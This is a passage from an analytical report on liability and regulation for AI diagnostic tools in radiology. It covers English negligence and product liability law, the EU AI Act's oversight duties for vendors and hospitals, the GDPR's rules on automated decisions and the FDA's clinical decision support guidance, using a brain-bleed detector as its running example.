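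*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an earlier experiment on treatment decisions. Each of 2,000 American adults read one of four stories in which an AI recommended either standard or non-standard care and a doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in all four. Respondents judged doctors more favourably for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. Doctors who rejected advice to give non-standard care got no similar benefit, even though they had provided standard care.

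These respondents answered alone and online, without hearing expert witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors. In England, a judge normally decides a negligence claim without a jury. But doctors act on what they expect a court to do, and a radiologist who had read the first study would have good reason to report every flagged scan as a possible bleed. She would then let most of the software's false alarms through, although removing them is one of the main ways a reviewer can help patients.

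### What negligence law asks about the clinician

Someone is liable in negligence if they owed the patient a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the harm by that failure. In medical cases, English courts apply the Bolam test, from a 1957 case, under which a doctor has not been negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did. Under a later case, Bolitho, that opinion must also withstand logical analysis.

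In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group chaired by one of England's most senior judges, published a legal statement on harm caused by AI. The statement does not bind the courts, but it is the fullest account so far of how English law would probably apply. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that the Bolam test still applies to doctors, and that experts will tell the court what a reasonable professional would have done with the same task in the same situation. A clinician who does not understand the tool well enough, or does not properly oversee its outputs, risks a finding of negligence. A radiologist who declines to use software that is good at finding tumours may also risk one if her reasons do not withstand logical analysis.

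This standard is fairer to clinicians than the phrase "liability sink" suggests, because it takes their circumstances into account. It could also be too lenient. If most departments come to expect radiologists to sign AI drafts within seconds, experts may testify that doing so is accepted practice. Under the Bolitho requirement, a judge could still find that the practice made no sense for scans on which a missed bleed can kill.

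The radiologist who gave up his own suspicion because the software had a better record might well win a negligence case. Clyde & Co expect a defendant in his position to argue that he did not breach his duty, because relying on the tool was reasonable. If that argument succeeded, the legal result would match the view of the philosophers who think he is not to blame, but the patient's family would get nothing from him.

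A harmed patient might still have a claim against the hospital. An NHS trust owes its patients a non-delegable duty of care, so it remains responsible for their care even when someone else provides part of it. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) reproduces the taskforce's example of a trust that buys a diagnostic tool from a developer and cannot escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect. The duty clearly helps the patient if the developer was careless. It may not help if everyone took reasonable care and the software was still wrong, because the duty is ordinarily to see that people take care, not to guarantee the result.

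The patient must also prove causation. Suppose a radiologist carelessly misses a bleed on a scan, and prompt surgery would have saved 40% of patients like this one. English courts ask what would probably have happened with proper care. This patient would probably have died anyway, so the family would normally lose. According to Clyde & Co, the taskforce sees no reason in principle why courts could not apply a more generous test in AI cases, under which a claim can succeed if the negligence materially contributed to the damage. If the complaint is that the hospital failed to use AI or used it badly, someone also has to work out what the software would have reported if used properly, which may be impossible once the vendor has updated it.

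NHS Resolution advises hospitals to record which version of a tool was in use at any time, and clinicians to document any reasons for following or overriding its recommendations. It expects patients to sue the NHS body that treated them far more often than the developer, and acknowledges that no case law has yet clarified the standard of care.

### When the product is at fault

Under product liability law, a patient who proves that a defective product injured her does not have to prove that anyone was careless. In practice this could decide the case, because she is unlikely to find out what the developer's engineers knew.

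In Great Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies this rule to goods and electricity, and software supplied on its own does not clearly count as either. Clyde & Co think a chatbot may not count as a product, while radiology equipment containing AI might. So a patient's rights could depend on whether her hospital bought the bleed detector as part of a scanner or downloaded it separately.

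The European Union has closed this gap with a new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product however it is supplied, and applies to products that reach the market after that date. A patient must still prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them. But if her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that the defect or link is likely. A patient whose bleed was missed and who has no access to the software's weights has a good chance of meeting these conditions. Manufacturers keep some defences, such as showing that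 nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may limit this defence.

Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* notes that the directive also applies in Northern Ireland but not in Great Britain. A patient in Belfast may therefore soon be able to claim against a maker of standalone software without proving fault, while a patient in Liverpool with the same injury from the same program may not.

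A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped patients whose claims depend on proving fault. The European Commission proposed it in 2022. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Claims against doctors and hospitals therefore still depend on each country's negligence law. This leaves patients better equipped to sue the manufacturer than the hospital, although most claims so far have been against hospitals.

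### Can a duty to override protect the manufacturer?

If software misses a bleed, its manufacturer will point out that the instructions told a radiologist to read every scan. Giorgetti and colleagues argue that the AI Act's oversight requirement also indirectly assigns some responsibility to the doctor, although the Act does not regulate liability.

Under the new directive, if the radiologist's mistake and a defect in the software both caused the harm, the patient can claim full compensation from the manufacturer. National law may then let the manufacturer recover part of it from the hospital, so the duty to override affects how much each of them pays.

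The duty matters more when the court decides whether the software was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect, and courts consider its instructions and its reasonably foreseeable use. A detector that misses 15% of bleeds might be acceptable as an aid to radiologists who read every scan, but software sold to clear scans without a radiologist would probably be defective with the same miss rate. A manufacturer that requires human review can therefore sell less accurate software and still argue that it was safe enough.

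A good answer to this argument is that manufacturers can foresee that radiologists will rely too much on their products, since experiments have repeatedly found that people miss many of an AI's errors. According to the directive's preamble, warnings alone do not make an otherwise defective product safe. A court could reasonably decide that an instruction to check everything is no defence if the manufacturer also advertised how much reading time its software would save. Until courts decide such cases, the duty to override gives manufacturers a plausible argument but does not make them immune from liability.

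### What Britain's commission left out

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which Britain's medicines regulator set up in 2025, knew that liability was a problem. It received 761 responses to its call for evidence, and Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* reports that 77% to 88% of respondents across all groups thought the legal framework was insufficient or had significant gaps. According to minutes of the commission's second meeting, members agreed that unclear liability was a significant barrier to using AI in health care.

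The commission's final report came out on 10 September 2026, the same day as NHS Resolution's guidance. In Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, Sarah Townley of Medical Protection welcomes the commission's recognition that clinicians could become a liability sink, and its view that they should not be accountable for risks they cannot realistically manage. In *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, the technology trade body techUK paraphrases the underlying principle, that nobody should be responsible for something they cannot understand, control or act on. The accountability argument depends on similar conditions of knowledge and control.

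The commission's practical proposals are more modest. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission wants contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers to set out each side's commitments on risk controls, so that frontline staff do not carry full responsibility after deployment. The commission also recommends that the health department bring organisations together so that patients can get redress when care falls below a reasonable standard. Townley was disappointed that the report did not specifically recommend updating product liability law.

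Her disappointment seems justified. A contract can settle whether the trust or the vendor bears a loss, but it does not normally give the patient a claim against the vendor, or stop the patient from suing a radiologist in private practice. The health commission's reticence is understandable, though, because the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, was already reviewing this law. The government agreed on 6 October to take forward all 44 of the health commission's recommendations, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). The Law Commission published its own proposals two days later.

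These would achieve most of what Medical Protection wants. Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026) reports that standalone software and AI systems would count as products and that their developers could be liable. When a defect is exceptionally difficult to prove, the defendant could either accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at half the patient's loss (£400,000 of an £800,000 loss, for example) and open to adjustment, or fight the claim and take on the burden of disproving the defect. This would spare some patients a long dispute among experts, though half the money may not pay for lifelong care after a brain injury. Lewis Silkin's *Law Commission Proposes Major Reform Of Product Liability Law* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date of the final report. The government will then decide whether to act, so British patients will probably wait until at least 2028 for any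 change.

### Who should pay

Medical Protection argues that liability should fall on whoever is best able to control or reduce the risk. Suppose a hospital could prevent two serious injuries a year by spending £300,000 on more reading time, and each injury leads to £500,000 in compensation. If the hospital pays the claims, the extra time saves it £700,000. If the radiologists' insurers pay, the hospital saves £300,000 by doing nothing. This rule is hard to apply because a court has to work out who controlled what. In the case of the bleeds that the detector missed after the hospital replaced its scanner, the hospital and the vendor could argue for years about who should have warned whom while the patient waits for compensation.

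Enterprise liability avoids this delay for the patient. The hospital would pay for injuries caused by substandard AI-assisted care, whichever person or product was at fault, and then recover what it could from the developer. Abulibdeh and colleagues similarly propose moving liability from clinicians to organisations. NHS patients already have something similar, since they can sue a trust for its employees' negligence and the trust cannot escape liability by blaming its supplier. However, NHS trusts share the cost of claims through a national scheme, which weakens the incentive to improve unless each trust's contributions reflect its own record. A small private hospital might decide it could not afford the risk and go without useful software.

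Developers could instead agree by contract to indemnify the hospital. NHS Resolution wants suppliers to hold adequate cover, and it wants contracts to give the NHS a clear way to recover its money. This is sensible, and hospitals can negotiate these terms without waiting for Parliament. But an indemnity from a start-up with few assets is worth little without insurance behind it. The developer may also make the indemnity conditional on a radiologist having reviewed every scan, in which case the hospital would lose its protection when review had been inadequate.

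Under no-fault compensation, a public fund pays injured patients without anyone having to prove negligence or a defect, as New Zealand has long done for injuries from medical treatment. This is the best remedy for the deferential radiologist's patient, who may have no successful claim against anyone. It also removes some of the pressure to find a culprit, so staff may be more willing to report mistakes. But the fund still has to separate the harm done by a late diagnosis from the harm done by the bleed itself. Developers and hospitals also lose a financial reason to prevent the next injury if they pay nothing towards the fund, though charging them according to their safety record would restore some of it.

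Phillips argues for negligence law over blaming the manufacturer for everything, because negligence is flexible enough for courts to ask who owed the patient care and what standard they should have met. That flexibility is also a reason to keep clinicians liable, since a radiologist may be the last person who can stop an error and may have information about the patient that the software lacks. If the law excused every doctor who followed an AI's output, she could be liable only when she disagreed with it, which would give her a legal reason to stop checking for errors.

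It is unclear how much the threat of liability makes clinicians check an AI's output. Greater accountability has done little to reduce automation bias so far, and liability does not give a radiologist more time if her hospital allows her only a few seconds per scan. The mock-juror results suggest that liability also encourages her to defer to a flag she thinks is wrong. These are good reasons not to make her liable for every error she fails to catch, but they do not excuse a radiologist who had ten minutes to read a scan with an obvious bleed and did not look at it.

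The law should therefore judge the radiologist by what a reasonable radiologist could have done with the time and information she had, and hold the hospital responsible for the pace of work and the developer for the product. Courts can apply that rule only if they can establish what happened during the shift, so hospitals should record how many scans she had to read that night and how long the scan in question was open on her screen, as well as the reasons for each override.

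## What European Union law requires

Negligence and product liability law deal with harm that has already happened to patients. The European Union also has rules that aim to prevent harm, which place duties on the company that makes the software and the hospital that uses it. The most important are in the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that covers medical AI alongside the older laws on medical devices. Its oversight duties for devices do not apply until 2 August 2028, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2027.

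Until then, a bleed detector in a European hospital is subject to the device laws, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and a few general parts of the AI Act. One of those parts requires employers to help their staff understand AI. The Omnibus softened this requirement, so a hospital does not have to guarantee that any particular radiologist reaches a given level of knowledge.

### How a medical device becomes high-risk

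The oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" AI systems. Under Article 6(1), medical AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device laws require an independent assessment before it goes on sale. Notified bodies, which are organisations approved by national authorities, carry out these assessments.

Whether a device needs a notified body depends mainly on its class. The Medical Devices Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Under its Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could seriously worsen someone's health or lead to surgery, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. A bleed detector is therefore at least class IIa, and there is a good case for class III because a missed bleed can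 kill.

Devices in class IIa and above need assessment by a notified body, so nearly all diagnostic AI will be high-risk under the AI Act. The MDCG, the committee of national representatives that coordinates device regulation, confirms this in MDCG 2025-6, a question-and-answer document that the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board also endorsed (MDCG, 2025). A device's class determines whether it is high-risk, but high-risk status does not change its class.

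MDCG treats devices that a hospital makes for its own use as falling outside Article 6(1), because no notified body assesses them. The Medical Devices Regulation allows such devices if, among other conditions, no equivalent product on the market meets the patients' needs. A hospital that trains its own bleed detector may therefore not have the oversight duties that would apply if it bought one, although in-house software can miss bleeds just as easily. However, a detector that reorders the reading queue could arguably still be high-risk, because Annex III of the AI Act separately lists systems for triaging emergency patients.

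The Omnibus also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI that only makes a device more convenient or efficient no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger someone. The law firm Taylor Wessing welcomes this as a way to keep minor features out of the high-risk category. A vendor could not use this change to exempt software that reorders head scans by calling the software an efficiency tool, because it is itself a medical device and a patient could die if it failed.

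### What Article 14 requires of the vendor

Article 14 is addressed to the "provider", meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The vendor is the provider of the bleed detector. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the official text, as it stood on 27 July 2026, in five paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 requires the vendor to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Because of the word "effectively", a screen and an off switch may not be enough. A reading queue that leaves a missed bleed at the back, with nothing to draw attention to it, might not meet this requirement.

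Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the vendor has met the Act's other requirements. The risks include those from misuse that the vendor could reasonably foresee. Such misuse can result from foreseeable human behaviour, under the Act's definitions as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A vendor that instructs radiologists to study every scan must therefore also plan for those who will sign off within seconds.

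Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and setting. The vendor can build them into the product where technically feasible, or identify them for the hospital to carry out. For example, the vendor could make the software refuse blurred scans, and tell the hospital to limit how long an unflagged scan may wait.

Paragraph 4 lists five things that the vendor must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

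1. They must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults. The vendor of the detector in the five-month test would have to tell radiologists that it finds fewer than half of the bleeds in the brain's fluid-filled chambers.
2. They must be able to stay aware of automation bias.
3. They must be able to interpret the output correctly. If the software gives a scan a score of 0.6, the radiologist needs to know whether this means a 60% chance of bleeding or only that the scan ranks above one with a score of 0.5.
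4. They must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. They must be able to intervene or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state. For a reading queue, a safe state would be a return to order of arrival, and an empty list would not be.

Paragraph 5 applies only to systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

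Article 14 mainly reflects the safety argument, since it treats oversight as a way to reduce risks. Its reference to fundamental rights leaves some room for the dignity argument, because dignity is the first right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. But the article does not give patients a right to a human decision.

### What Article 26 requires of the hospital

The European Commission's *Article 26* covers the "deployer", meaning whoever uses an AI system under their own authority for professional purposes. A hospital that deploys a system must use it according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements come close to the four conditions for meaningful oversight, but they leave out time. A hospital that gives a well-trained consultant ten seconds per scan could argue that it has complied. The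 best reply is that consultants lack the "necessary support" to oversee software if their employer gives them too little time to look at the images.

The hospital must also monitor how the system works. If it has reason to think that normal use may endanger patients, it must suspend the system and inform the vendor and the authorities without undue delay. It must report serious incidents immediately. If the hospital controls the input data, it must make sure they suit the system's purpose. This duty applies to the case of the replacement scanner that caused the detector to miss small bleeds, because the hospital chose the scanner and could have tested the software on the scanner's images.

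Together, the two articles would divide the work on the bleed detector roughly as follows:

| Duty | Who | With the bleed detector | Document that shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design for oversight (14(1), 14(3)) | Vendor | Shows its marks beside the images and can be switched off | Technical documentation |
| Explain limits and outputs (14(4)(a), (c)) | Vendor | Gives miss rates by type of bleed and lists suitable scanners | Instructions for use |
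| Help overseers stay aware of automation bias (14(4)(b)) | Vendor | Tests what radiologists do when a flag is missing | Usability report |
| Assign overseers (26(2)) | Hospital | Names radiologists for the scans and a safety lead for the queue | Written assignments, rotas, training records |
| Check input data (26(4)) | Hospital | Tries the software on images from a new scanner | Test report |
| Monitor, report and suspend (26(5)) | Hospital | Reviews overrides and missed bleeds each month | Minutes and incident reports |
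| Keep logs (26(6)) | Hospital | Stores the software's automatic records of its operation | Log files |

The Act itself requires the technical documentation, instructions and logs. It mostly leaves hospitals free to organise oversight, so the other documents are examples of how they could prove that oversight took place. Hospitals need to keep logs for only six months unless another law or the system's purpose requires a longer period. Six months is too short to help many patients who sue, so a sensible hospital would keep the logs for as long as it keeps the scans.

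Neither article gives the clinician duties of her own. According to HLC's *EU AI Act and MDR regulate AI-enabled devices*, the deployer in a hospital is the institution, though the roles may overlap in a small practice. MDCG also warns against equating the deployer with the "user" in the device laws, who can be an individual doctor or a patient. If a hospital radiologist approves a wrong output without looking at the scan, she hasn't broken the AI Act, although she may have been negligent and breached her professional duties. A radiologist who runs her own practice is a deployer and would have to assign the oversight to herself.

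Article 26 therefore supports safety and addresses part of the accountability argument. It requires the hospital to choose people who understand the system and have authority over it. The logs help others find out what happened, but the article does not require the hospital to make the people it chooses answer to the patient.

The patient may not learn that the hospital used AI. Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires deployers to inform people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, but only if the system is listed in Annex III. A bleed detector that is high-risk only because it is a medical device is not listed there.

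### Does the Act forbid autonomous systems?

The text of the AI Act does not support the claim, made in some radiology papers, that its oversight requirement rules out autonomous AI. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, and it matches the oversight measures to the system's "level of autonomy", which would make little sense if autonomy were illegal. Paragraph 5 is even stronger evidence because it explicitly requires people to confirm an output before anyone acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification.

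MDCG also assumes that highly autonomous devices can be lawful, since its non-binding guidance advises on how to design them. Its example is a surgical robot that should not let a person intervene at a critical moment if doing so would leave the patient at risk. Autonomous reporting also already exists in Europe. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a class IIb certificate for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays without a radiologist when they show no abnormality.

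The best argument for a ban relies on the overseer's power to override an output "in any particular situation". If software clears a head scan that nobody opens, nobody can override the result. However, the Act requires this power only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and a hospital can preserve much of it. Doctors could exclude patients on blood thinners from automatic reporting, ask a radiologist to read any cleared scan and withdraw a report that looks wrong. If nobody on the night shift could do any of this, the set-up would probably fail Article 14. No court has yet decided how much of the override power a hospital must preserve.

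Radiation protection law comes closer to requiring a doctor. Directive 2013/59/Euratom requires every medical exposure to radiation, including a CT scan, to take place under the clinical responsibility of a practitioner, which includes evaluating the outcome. A national authority could take this to mean that a doctor must look at every head scan, or it could accept a doctor who takes responsibility for a tested system and decides which scans the system may report. The directive does not cover MRI, which uses no ionising radiation, so it would not apply to the software that rules out prostate disease on its own.

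The manufacturer of an autonomous system must still satisfy a notified body that the system's benefits outweigh its risks. For a bleed detector that misses 15% of bleeds, this requirement would be a much bigger obstacle than Article 14.

### Can anyone enforce awareness of automation bias?

The Act requires the vendor to supply the system in a way that enables radiologists to stay aware of automation bias, but does not require the radiologists themselves to be aware of it. Clinicians can know about the bias and still miss the software's errors, as the doctors in the Pakistani trial may have done after their 20-hour course. A warning in the instructions may therefore be inadequate, though a vendor might argue that it is enough.

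*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) finds that it is hard to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer recognises automation bias, and expects compliance tests to be complex. An inspector can easily check whether radiologists attended a course, but attendance does not show how they read scans. Override rates are also ambiguous, because a radiologist who almost never overrules the software may be inattentive, or the software may be very good.

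The device laws give notified bodies a better way to enforce the duty. Manufacturers must reduce the risk of errors in use, and MDCG explains that human oversight can count as one of their risk control measures. They must first make the design safe, then add protections such as alarms, and finally provide safety information for the risks that remain. A warning about automation bias is safety information, which has the lowest priority, so a notified body can ask a vendor that offers only a warning why it did not change the design.

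It could also ask for measurements. Suppose a vendor has 20 radiologists read the same set of head scans with and without the software, including some scans with bleeds that the software misses. If they find 85% of those bleeds unaided but only 60% with the software, the design has a problem that a warning is unlikely to fix. The vendor might hide the output until the radiologist has recorded a reading, then repeat the test. The test cannot show what happens on a busy night shift, so the hospital's monitoring matters too.

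Regulators will be able to fine vendors and hospitals up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. Each member state decides how far these fines apply to public bodies, so some public hospitals may not face them. Regulators can enforce requirements for tests, training and monitoring much more easily than requirements about a person's state of mind.

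### Automated decisions under the GDPR

*How to Test for Compliance* and the researcher Cornelia Kutterer, in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, mention the GDPR as a possible source of ideas about human oversight. The GDPR already applies, and the AI Act leaves it in place. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

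The exceptions are narrower for health data. A decision based solely on automated processing may use such data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Both require suitable safeguards. Providing health care, which allows hospitals to use patient data for most other purposes, isn't a sufficient ground, and neither is an emergency in which the patient cannot consent.

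In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what counts as a decision in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that people would repay their debts, and a bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that people could otherwise lose the protection of Article 22 because two organisations had divided the work. It also held that Article 22 is a general prohibition, so people don't have to invoke it.

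A bleed detector also calculates a probability about a person, and a doctor may act on it. If a radiologist signs every draft within seconds, the decisions could count as automated despite her signature. European data protection authorities already hold that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. If she studies the scan, the decision is hers and Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply.

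The reading queue may cause more difficulty, although it looks less autonomous. Nobody approves the order, so the ranking is solely automated. Whether it significantly affects patients depends on the delay. Waiting ten extra minutes for someone to read a scan with no bleed probably doesn't count, but waiting three hours with an expanding bleed surely would.

When software reports normal scans on its own, Article 22 probably doesn't apply if an emergency doctor still examines the patient and decides on the discharge. If the department discharges everyone with a normal report, the case closely resembles SCHUFA. The hospital would then need explicit consent, which a confused patient with a head injury cannot give, or a national law that permits the practice.

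The judgment may not extend this far. The Court ruled on a score that another company used to make, carry out or end a contract, and it has not applied the same reasoning to clinical care. A court could also treat a scan result as evidence about the patient's condition, much like a blood test, rather than as the decision itself.

Article 22 is the part of EU law closest to the dignity argument. It applies even if the automated decision is correct, and the right to be heard resembles the weaker version of the argument that Crootof and colleagues describe. Article 22 also supports accountability, because someone has to respond when the patient contests the decision. It does little for safety in an emergency, because if the software misses a bleed overnight, the patient has no reason to contest the normal report until it may be too late.

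### Will devices stay under the AI Act?

The lawmakers who agreed the Omnibus also had to decide whether medical devices should remain directly subject to the AI Act. On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed a revision of the two device laws that would also amend the AI Act (Kaufmann, Eisenmenger and Fröhlich, 2026, *Simplification for AI Medical Devices?*). A central part of the plan was to move devices from Section A to Section B of Annex I (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026, *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices*). Only a few articles of the AI Act apply to products in Section B, and Articles 14 and 26 are not among them, so any oversight duties would have to come from the device laws.

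The European Parliament supported the same move in the Omnibus negotiations. The Council, which represents member states' governments, wanted to keep parallel requirements, and MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* reports that the Council's position prevailed. The final law moved only machinery to Section B. But the December proposal is a separate bill, still under negotiation when the Omnibus was agreed in May 2026, and both Taylor Wessing and MedTech Europe expected the argument to continue there. Medical devices remain in Section A, though lawmakers could still move them before August 2028.

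MedTech Europe, the trade association for medical technology companies, wants AI requirements included in the device laws, so that manufacturers have one route to compliance. A bleed detector already needs clinical evidence, risk management and a notified body's approval. A second law creates more work, and two authorities could interpret similar requirements differently. The Omnibus's preamble recognises both problems and the particular burden on small companies.

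One argument against the move, noted by MDCG, is that the device laws do not explicitly address the risks specific to AI, such as bias in the training data. Manufacturers can also avoid much of the duplication already, because the AI Act lets them use one set of technical documentation, one quality management system and one assessment procedure for both laws. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, adds that the choice of section does not change what developers must achieve, since the AI Act's requirements would otherwise have gone into the device laws.

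This may be true for developers, but not necessarily for hospitals, because the device laws mainly regulate manufacturers. When the Omnibus moved machinery to Section B, it required the Commission to carry over the AI Act's requirements for system design and several of the provider's duties, but not Article 26. If lawmakers treated medical devices the same way, vendors would still have to build software that people could oversee, but EU law might no longer require hospitals to assign anyone competent to oversee it. Because hospitals control so many of the conditions for meaningful oversight, this possible gap is the best reason to keep devices in Section A, or at least to copy Article 26 into the device laws before moving them.

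The Omnibus offers industry a smaller concession. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where manufacturers can skip some of the AI Act's requirements because a law such as the Medical Devices Regulation gives equal or better protection. Parliament and the Council can each block its decision. The power covers Article 14 but not Article 26, so the Commission cannot use it to reduce the hospital's duties. The Commission would struggle to justify removing much of Article 14, because the device laws have no equally specific rules on human oversight. It could more easily justify removing overlapping rules on risk management.

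### Standards, guidance and older products

Vendors still have little detailed guidance on how to comply with Article 14. Harmonised standards are technical documents that the EU recognises as a way to meet a legal requirement, so a vendor that follows one is presumed to comply. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on logging, transparency and human oversight, but standards are late, which the Omnibus gave as a main reason for its postponement. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14. It may help vendors prepare, but it does not create the same presumption.

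MDCG 2025-6, which the European Commission announced on 19 June 2025 (*MDCG 2025-6*, 2025), remains the main guidance for devices. The consultancy OpenRegulatory still listed it as current on 12 August 2026 (*MDCG 2025-6*, 2026). It predates the Omnibus, but its account of which devices are high-risk still holds because devices stayed in Section A. It is less useful on oversight, where it mostly restates the Act and does not specify how many missed errors a notified body should accept. By 1 August 2027, the Commission must publish guidelines on how to combine the AI Act's requirements with the device laws.

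Before the Omnibus became law, Team-NB warned that notified bodies might not be able to start applying for approval under the AI Act until early 2027, leaving less than two years to approve them and assess every device. Without changes, it expected bottlenecks and a failed implementation. The final text reduces this risk by letting existing device assessors that meet certain conditions assess AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026. They must apply for full approval by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties begin, so delays could still leave vendors waiting.

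Even after August 2028, many hospitals will use software that never had to meet Article 14. The Act will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after that date. If a vendor sells one copy of a bleed detector in July 2028 and leaves the design unchanged, it can keep selling that model to other hospitals without meeting the new requirements. The duties in Article 26 would not apply to those hospitals' use of it either. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, which should cover at least some public hospitals. A private hospital could still buy the old model in 2031, and the vendor would have a reason not to improve it, since a significant design change would bring it under the Act.

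## What United States law requires

The United States has no counterpart to Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, and no federal statute imposes a general duty to keep clinical AI under human oversight. Duties to involve a person come from the limits of medical device regulation, state laws about work reserved for licensed professionals, civil-rights rules, and conditions set by payers and accreditors. Whether anyone must check an AI's output can therefore depend on what data the software analyses, which state the hospital is in, and whether the decision is about giving care or paying for it.

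### Clinician review as a way out of regulation

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed some clinical decision support from this definition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January, explains the four criteria that exempt software must meet:

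1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on it.

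Software that meets all four criteria can be sold without the FDA assessing its accuracy, so the fourth makes the exemption depend on a human reviewer. This follows the safety argument, since a clinician who can see why the software recommends something may notice when it is wrong. But the Cures Act accepts the possibility of oversight in place of an assessment, while the AI Act requires oversight in addition to the independent assessment that risky devices already need.

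To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the maker identify the intended users, patients and input data, and describe in plain language how it developed and tested the software. The output should also flag missing patient information, such as a test result. One of the guidance's examples is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. It remains a device because the doctor cannot tell which data it used from the patient's record, whether the developers tested it on separate data, or which factors mattered most.

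The criterion concerns what the maker intends and what the product makes possible, and does not require a clinician to review anything. Doctors who accept every suggestion unread do not break the device rules. It is also unclear whether seeing the basis of a recommendation protects patients. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, image-based explanations gave clinicians no significant protection from a biased AI. The exemption does not cover software that analyses images, but the result is still a reason to test whether clinicians can catch errors in exempt products. The FDA notes only that developers may need usability testing in some cases.

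Unlike Article 26, the guidance accounts for the time that review takes. The FDA does not consider software for a critical, time-sensitive decision to meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician probably won't have time to review the basis for the software's recommendation. The agency also says that urgency increases automation bias. This applies only when the urgency is part of the software's intended use, so software meant for non-urgent decisions does not become a device because a hospital gives its doctors too little time to review the recommendations.

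Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) points out that the 2026 guidance relies on the same statutory framework as before. The FDA did change its reading of the third criterion. According to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, the agency now more explicitly permits software to give a single recommendation instead of a list. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. The National Law Review notes that the first version, dated 6 January, also removed most of the wording under which time-critical software automatically failed the third criterion. The FDA now considers time pressure mainly under the fourth criterion.

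These changes make the fourth criterion more important. They may also make it harder to satisfy in practice, because a doctor who receives one possible diagnosis, rather than five to choose from, can accept it with a click.

### The head scan is still a medical device

The bleed detector analyses a CT scan, so it fails the first criterion and remains a device however carefully a radiologist reviews its output. Examples in the FDA's guidance show where the boundary lies for related software:

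| Software | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishes a bleed from a blocked artery by analysing images | Device | Analyses a medical image |
| Uses a radiologist's report on a suspected stroke patient's head CT to advise whether to start a particular drug | Device | Directs a time-critical treatment |
| Raises an alarm for stroke or sepsis from patient information | Device | Supports a time-critical decision |
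| Drafts a summary with one diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only that diagnosis is clinically appropriate | A professional reviews, revises and finalises it |
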